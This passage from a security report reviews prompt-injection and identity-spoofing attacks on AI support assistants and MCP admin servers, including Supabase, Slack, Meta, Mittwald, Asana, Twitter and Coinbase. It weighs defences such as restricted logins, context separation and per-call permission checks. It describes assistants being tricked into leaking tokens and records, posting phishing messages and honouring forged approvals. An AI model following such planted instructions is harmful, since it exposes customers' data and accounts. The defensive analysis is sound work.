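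Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules inside the database that control which rows each login may read or change. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes who had which login in this scenario.

| Party | Login | What the login allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Public login | Opening tickets and writing messages in them |
| Human support agent | Limited support role | Reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
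| Developer's assistant | Service credential exempt from the row rules | Reading and changing every row of every table |

The support role's permissions were properly restricted. If an assistant using the support agent's login had followed the instruction, the database would have blocked it from reading the token table. The ticket became dangerous only when someone with wider access asked an assistant to read it.

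This could happen at the subscription company too. An engineer investigating a billing bug might open Ms Novak's ticket with an assistant that can query the whole database, and the limits on the six-tool server would not apply to that assistant. The company therefore needs to know which other assistants read its tickets and what they can do.

Giving the developer's assistant a login with fewer permissions would have stopped the attack. A read-only setting would have stopped the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket, which removes one part of the lethal trifecta. But the assistant would still have read the tokens and could have leaked them through any other connected tool that sends data out. The developer might also have noticed a query on the token table, which has nothing to do with listing tickets.

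Pomerium, which sells a gateway that checks calls between assistants and servers, describes a central gateway as the only viable design. A gateway could have blocked the query, but so could the weaker login, which requires no extra product. Pomerium also calls the case a data leak, although it was a staged demonstration.

### Supabase's reply and the case for separate contexts

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that anyone who connects an assistant to a live production database without further safeguards risks a leak. But Supabase says nobody has reported a customer losing data this way, and it denies that MCP bypasses row-level security. It says the rules remain in force, although a server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. That is accurate, since the database enforced its rules on every login they covered. The assistant's login was exempt, so the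 remedy is to change that login rather than the rules.

The absence of reported leaks is weak evidence that none have occurred. Supabase has an interest in saying there are no reports, and a leak of this kind would appear in the database's records as an ordinary query from an authorised login.

Supabase had tried to make the model more careful by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow instructions found in the data. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with a second model that looks for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect an assistant directly to production data, and to use a test database or anonymised records instead.

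That advice suits developers building an application, which is what Supabase designed its server for, but a support team can't refund a customer from an anonymised record. Supabase also recommends restricting the available tools, logging every query and keeping manual approval switched on. It warns that people tire of approving requests, and that part of a request may be off the screen when they approve it.

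A more thorough remedy is to separate the contexts, the text that each model works from. In the Supabase scenario, one context contained both a stranger's message and the means to query every table. CaMeL avoids this by having one model read tickets and another plan tool calls. Supabase suggests it for companies that run the whole system themselves. In a simpler version, ordinary code between the two models passes on only values that match a fixed format.

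For the subscription company, the form could have three fields: the ticket number, the type of request (chosen from a short list), and the month of the payment. An instruction to copy a table of tokens would not fit in any of them. An attacker could still make the reading model enter "refund" for a customer who only wanted an invoice, so the code would have to compare the values with the company's records.

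Like other defences outside the model, separation doesn't depend on the model ignoring hostile instructions. Programmers have had little success cleaning hostile text before passing it to software that acts on it, and warning the model is a weaker version of the same approach. But separation can be impractical. An assistant like Cursor keeps everything in a single context, so its users can't add the separation themselves. Support requests also vary more than a form allows, and if the company adds a free-text "notes" field for unusual tickets, hidden instructions can pass through it.

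### Chatbots that did not check who was asking

A customer-service chatbot usually has access to every customer's account, so it has to establish which customer it is talking to. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes several ways to defeat that check. The article is based on De Ceukelaire's talk at the DEF CON hacker conference. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The research earned more than $50,000 in such payments over a few weekends, so companies evidently took some of the flaws seriously. But many of the examples use placeholder names, and it isn't always clear which attacks worked on a live system. The article also gives no count of chatbots that resisted the attacks.

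Some chatbots accepted an email's sender address as proof of identity, although anyone can fake it. An attacker could pose as a customer, ask for account details and arrange to receive a copy of the reply. Verifying the sender doesn't always help, because an email can carry more than one sender address. The mail system may verify the attacker's address while the chatbot looks up the victim's account.

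In another attack, the email actually came from the victim's mail system. The attacker emailed the victim, whose out-of-office reply was on, and put the instruction in the subject line. The automatic reply repeated the subject line and went to the chatbot.

A company could prevent all three by requiring customers to sign in before the chatbot reads or changes anything in their account. One-time codes are a weaker protection. De Ceukelaire found a chatbot that limited guesses at a code but treated different spellings of the same email address as different people, so an attacker could get more guesses. A caller to an automated phone line may also be able to get more guesses by hanging up and calling again. The limit should apply to the account, whatever address or channel the request comes from.

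These attacks also weaken the refund rule in the previous section, which requires the payment to belong to the customer who opened the ticket. If the support application attributes a forged email to Ms Novak, the rule will allow a refund of her payment. Changing her email address would be far more useful to the attacker than a refund. The subscription company could accept address changes only from customers who have signed in. Customers who have lost access to their mailbox could still make the change if they remember their password.

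A few of the flaws had little to do with language models. One chatbot copied the customer's email address, unaltered, into a request to another system, and a specially written address made that system return another customer's profile. Programmers have long known to check or encode such inputs. The refund tool should likewise accept a customer number only if it consists of digits.

### Deceiving the person who approves

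Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe attacks on the employee who supervises the assistant. An email can contain both a formatted and a plain-text version of its message. An attacker can put a harmless request in the formatted version, which the employee reads, and an instruction in the plain-text version, which the assistant reads. The employee can't detect this by reading carefully, so the support application should give the assistant exactly the text that appears on the employee's screen.

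Another attack forges a conversation's history. Support software often splits an email into separate messages wherever it finds quoted text. In the example, the attacker typed a fake quoted reply in which the support team approved a $4,200 refund. The software displayed it as a real message from the team, and the assistant treated it as an approval. A server should recognise an approval only if an employee has pressed the button that records one. On the six-tool server, the 50-euro limit would have blocked this refund, but a forged approval for 40 euros could still succeed.

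An attacker can also plant false information where the assistant looks up company policy. Some companies build this source by automatically collecting pages from their own website. In one example, the collected pages included public forum comments, and the assistant cited a comment about an invented discount code as if it were official. An employee who checks the citation sees a page on the company's own site. The company can avoid this by giving the assistant only approved policy documents instead of the whole website.

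### Assistants for employees

The chatbots above dealt directly with customers. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede reports a month-long test of two assistants that employees used at work, one for IT and security requests and the other for helping developers. Because both were in real use, the test conditions were closer to those of a limited admin server than in most demonstrations.

The assistants acted through service accounts that had more power than the employees making the requests. Checking the employee's own permissions at every call would address this. In conversations with several participants, an assistant revealed Gmail and Zoom data belonging to other employees. A tester got an assistant to post a phishing message in an all-staff channel. GitHub access continued after someone had explicitly disconnected it, so revocation needs to be tested separately.

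Checking the caller's permissions doesn't stop the assistant from exposing records to other people in a shared conversation. Suppose a team lead and a first-line employee are in the same Slack conversation, and the team lead asks for a record that only she may see. The server correctly allows the lookup, but the assistant posts the result where both can read it. The assistant should post only records that both may see. A simpler solution is to make the admin tools available only in private conversations.

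An earlier demonstration used a copy of a customer-service bot from the consultancy McKinsey. According to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, a researcher named Sharbat sent the copy a series of emails and persuaded it to email him the contents of a customer database, without anyone having to click on anything. Sharbat said such agents often filter inputs and outputs but have no filter between the model and its tools. A "find customer" tool that returns one record at a time would have helped here, because it can't send a whole database in response to one call. The subscription company also has no tool that emails arbitrary text.

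### Instagram accounts taken over

In a real breach, attackers stole Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to link a new email address, with no need for a hidden instruction. The assistant had the same kind of power as the subscription company's email tool.

Meta announced the assistant in March 2026. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises reporting by the news site 404 Media. The attackers first used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be in the account owner's region. Messages in a Telegram group suggested that the method had worked for several months before the press reported it in June. Tangermann writes that the new email address also let attackers complete two-factor authentication, but Meta says accounts with that protection were safe.

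A better model might have flagged some of the requests, but it would have had to infer from a conversation who owned the account. The website's code could have decided with certainty by refusing to send a reset code to an address that wasn't already on the account. The region check was no substitute because an attacker could easily fake the region.

### Fifty-six projects at Mittwald

The clearest breach of an MCP server with administrative powers happened at Mittwald, a German web-hosting company. Its customers, many of them web agencies, manage their sites through a control panel called mStudio, and Mittwald had built the server so that they could connect their own assistants to it. The dates come from the company's account, as reported by KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals.

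| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server |
| From 23 October | The attacker created test accounts and behaved like an ordinary customer |
| 27 October | The attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes |
| 4 November | Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, blocked the first account and shut down the MCP server |
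| 5 November | Mittwald locked the affected projects and closed access to mStudio |
| 7 November | mStudio reopened, but the MCP server stayed offline |

The attacker had only the rights of a new customer. The flaw exposed other customers' session tokens, the credentials that keep a user signed in. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach, which for an agency might include the websites of many clients. Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects. It said the attacker had not obtained passwords and that it had seen no sign of anyone publishing customer data. Mittwald told affected customers individually whether the attacker had taken files, databases or mailboxes, so outsiders don't know how much the attacker took.

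Mittwald has not disclosed the flaw, so it is impossible to say what would have prevented the breach. The detailed report the company promised had not appeared by 13 November. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that the fault could have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries.

Restricting tokens to certain projects or to read-only access, as KIberblick recommends, would have limited the damage. A stolen token for one project would have exposed only that project. Shorter token lifetimes would probably have helped less, because the flaw remained open for eight days after the first successful attack, and the attacker could have collected new tokens as customers used the server.

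Mittwald also told customers to look for SSH users they had not created. SSH is a way to log in to a server from a command line, and an intruder who creates an SSH user can return even after the company has revoked every stolen token. A limited admin server should therefore have no tool that creates logins or keys. A "change email address" tool comes close to creating a login, because whoever controls the new address can use it to reset the password.

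Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, believes the attacker used AI, because only seconds passed between steps that would have taken a person much longer. Martin notes that Mittwald offered no other evidence. An ordinary script can also work that fast, so the claim is unproven. Whether the attacker used AI makes little difference to the defence, because a server has to refuse another customer's token however quickly the request arrives.

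On the night before 12 November, attackers exploited a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the site offline and again closed mStudio and all SSH access as a precaution. It found no intrusion into internal systems, and customers' websites and mailboxes kept running. The MCP server was already offline, so this second attack is not evidence about the risks of MCP. By the afternoon of 13 November everything except the MCP server was back, and Mittwald was directing customers to its command-line tool instead.

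### Asana data in the wrong accounts

A server can expose data without an attacker. Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one customer's information to users at another. Lyons reports in The Register that the server was offline from 5 to 17 June. Asana said the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That is less than 1% of its more than 130,000 paying customers, but only those who used the new server were at risk.

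Asana told customers the bug "could have potentially exposed" information, in a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). The figure of 1,000 therefore doesn't mean strangers read the data of 1,000 companies. The exposure was also limited to the kinds of items the MCP user had permission to see, such as projects and tasks.

The boundary between customer organisations failed. Asana has not published the coding error, so it is unclear whether the server looked up the wrong data or delivered the right data to the wrong user. A test with two accounts at different organisations, each trying to read the other's tasks, might have caught a lookup error. A delivery error may appear only when many people use the server at once, in which case testing one user at a time would miss it.

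Only one organisation's staff use the subscription company's server, but it could mix up customers' records in a similar way. If the server caches lookup results, a bug could return Ms Novak's record when someone asks for Mr Horvat's.

### Replies delivered to the wrong employee

Many companies build MCP servers with an official SDK, a library of ready-made code. On 20 October 2026 the MCP project disclosed five flaws in its TypeScript SDK. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that three of them require server developers to make further changes after installing the update.

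| Flaw | Possible result | Is the update enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared connection code | One client receives another client's reply | No, developers must restructure the server |
| No check of a token's audience | The server accepts a token issued for another service | No, developers must switch on the check |
| No limit on the number of items in a request | One request crashes the server | No, developers must set a limit |
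| Client follows redirects to other sites | Another site may receive keys or request contents | Yes |
| Experimental tasks not tied to a session | The server does not keep one session's tasks separate from another's | Yes |

The first flaw comes from how clients number their requests. Each client counts up from 0, and the server uses the number to match a reply to its request. Suppose a team lead's fourth request asks for Ms Novak's record while a first-line employee's fourth request asks for an invoice. If the server handles both through one shared connection object, it could send Ms Novak's record to the first-line employee.

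Every permission check in this example works. The team lead is allowed to see the record, her token is valid, and the tool returns the correct customer. The formula for effective authority describes which calls succeed, but not who receives the answer. To test for this fault, the company would have to send simultaneous requests from two accounts and check that each reply goes to the right one.

Developers could easily make this mistake because the official examples for several popular web frameworks showed the unsafe pattern. The updated SDK blocks connection sharing, so an affected server stops working properly until someone rewrites the code that shares connections. A company that installs the update without testing it might blame the update and go back to the vulnerable version.

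The new audience check is off by default, and a developer has to make two changes to use it. If they make only the first, the server rejects every request, which reveals the mistake. If they make neither, the server keeps accepting tokens meant for other services, with no sign that anything is wrong. The subscription company should therefore test that its own server refuses a token from the lunch-ordering server.

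These flaws affect servers and clients that communicate over the web. According to KIberblick, they don't affect programs that run entirely on one computer. Mittwald's attacker began testing one day after the disclosure, but the dates alone don't establish a connection.

### Twitter and Coinbase without an assistant

Attackers took control of well-known Twitter accounts on 15 July 2020 through the company's own support tools. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its report that October. The attackers had phoned employees, pretended to be from the IT help desk and directed them to a false login page. Some of the first employees they deceived couldn't use the account tools. The attackers used those employees' access to learn how Twitter worked internally, then targeted colleagues who could use the tools.

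Twitter said the attackers targeted 130 accounts. They reset the passwords of 45 and posted from them, and they opened the private messages of 36. The state's report put the stolen bitcoin at more than $118,000. The tools worked as Twitter had designed them, but the person using them had taken over an employee's login. The attack would have been harder if fewer people had access, or if changes to prominent accounts had required a second employee's approval. Some employees completed the second step of the login for the attackers, so an ordinary one-time code wasn't enough. A physical security key that works only on the genuine site would have been stronger protection.

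Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said in a May 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that attackers had paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect customer information. These workers already had access to the information as part of their jobs. The attackers demanded $20 million to keep it private, and Coinbase refused. The company estimated that repairs and customer reimbursements would cost $180 million to $400 million.

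Coinbase notified the attorney general of Maine that the breach affected 69,461 people and began on 26 December 2024. The insiders obtained names, contact details, images of identity documents and account histories, but no passwords or direct access to customers' money. The attackers wanted the information so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency.

This is a serious objection to treating read-only tools as a safe starting point. Customer lookups at Coinbase led to larger losses than password resets did at Twitter, though the Twitter figure covers only the stolen bitcoin. A company that starts with a "find customer" tool and adds a refund tool months later may have introduced its most dangerous tool first.

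A daily limit on lookups would have given Coinbase only limited protection. The company learned of the full campaign on 11 May, 136 days after it began. If ten bribed employees had each hidden 50 unnecessary lookups a day among their normal work, they would have collected 68,000 records in that time, almost the number Coinbase reported. It would be more effective to allow a lookup only when the customer has an open ticket assigned to the employee making it. A bribed employee could still copy those records, but would have to wait for the right customers to write in or get an accomplice to send false tickets.

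Coinbase said its monitoring had caught some staff viewing data without a business reason in the preceding months, and that it had dismissed them. It evidently didn't recognise the full extent of the campaign until the ransom demand arrived. Logs can identify individual offenders, but someone also has to check whether several cases have the same cause.

### What a limited admin server would have changed

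The table compares each case with what would probably have happened if the people or chatbots involved had used a server like the subscription company's, which has six tools and checks permissions on every call.

| Case | Likely effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supabase demonstration | Much less harm | No tool can read a table of access tokens |
| Customer-service chatbots | Less harm from refunds, little change for accounts | Refunds have a limit, but an email change can still go to an impostor |
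| Assistants in Slack | Less harm | The server checks the employee instead of relying on a shared account |
| Instagram | Little change | The email tool would need the same missing ownership check |
| Mittwald | Less harm per stolen token, but the same kind of flaw could occur | Six tools expose less than a whole control panel |
| Asana and the SDK flaws | No protection | The fault is in the server itself |
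| Twitter | Little change for individual accounts | An email change followed by a password reset is enough |
| Coinbase | Depends on how lookups work | "Find customer" returns the information that the attackers wanted |

For a company that already has a sound admin panel, the server also adds another program that can fail. Asana's customers already had a working interface, and the new server created another way for their data to leak. The subscription company could reduce this risk by keeping its server on an internal network, since Mittwald's attacker got in by registering as a customer. An internal network wouldn't protect it from an attacker with a stolen employee login, as at Twitter.

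A bribed employee could copy customer records faster with an assistant, which can work through a list of names, than by opening each record by hand. If "find customer" accepts any name and has no limit, the subscription company would be worse off with the server than with a panel that shows one customer per page. Requiring an open ticket for each lookup would make the server safer than that panel, but the company could add the same rule to the panel.
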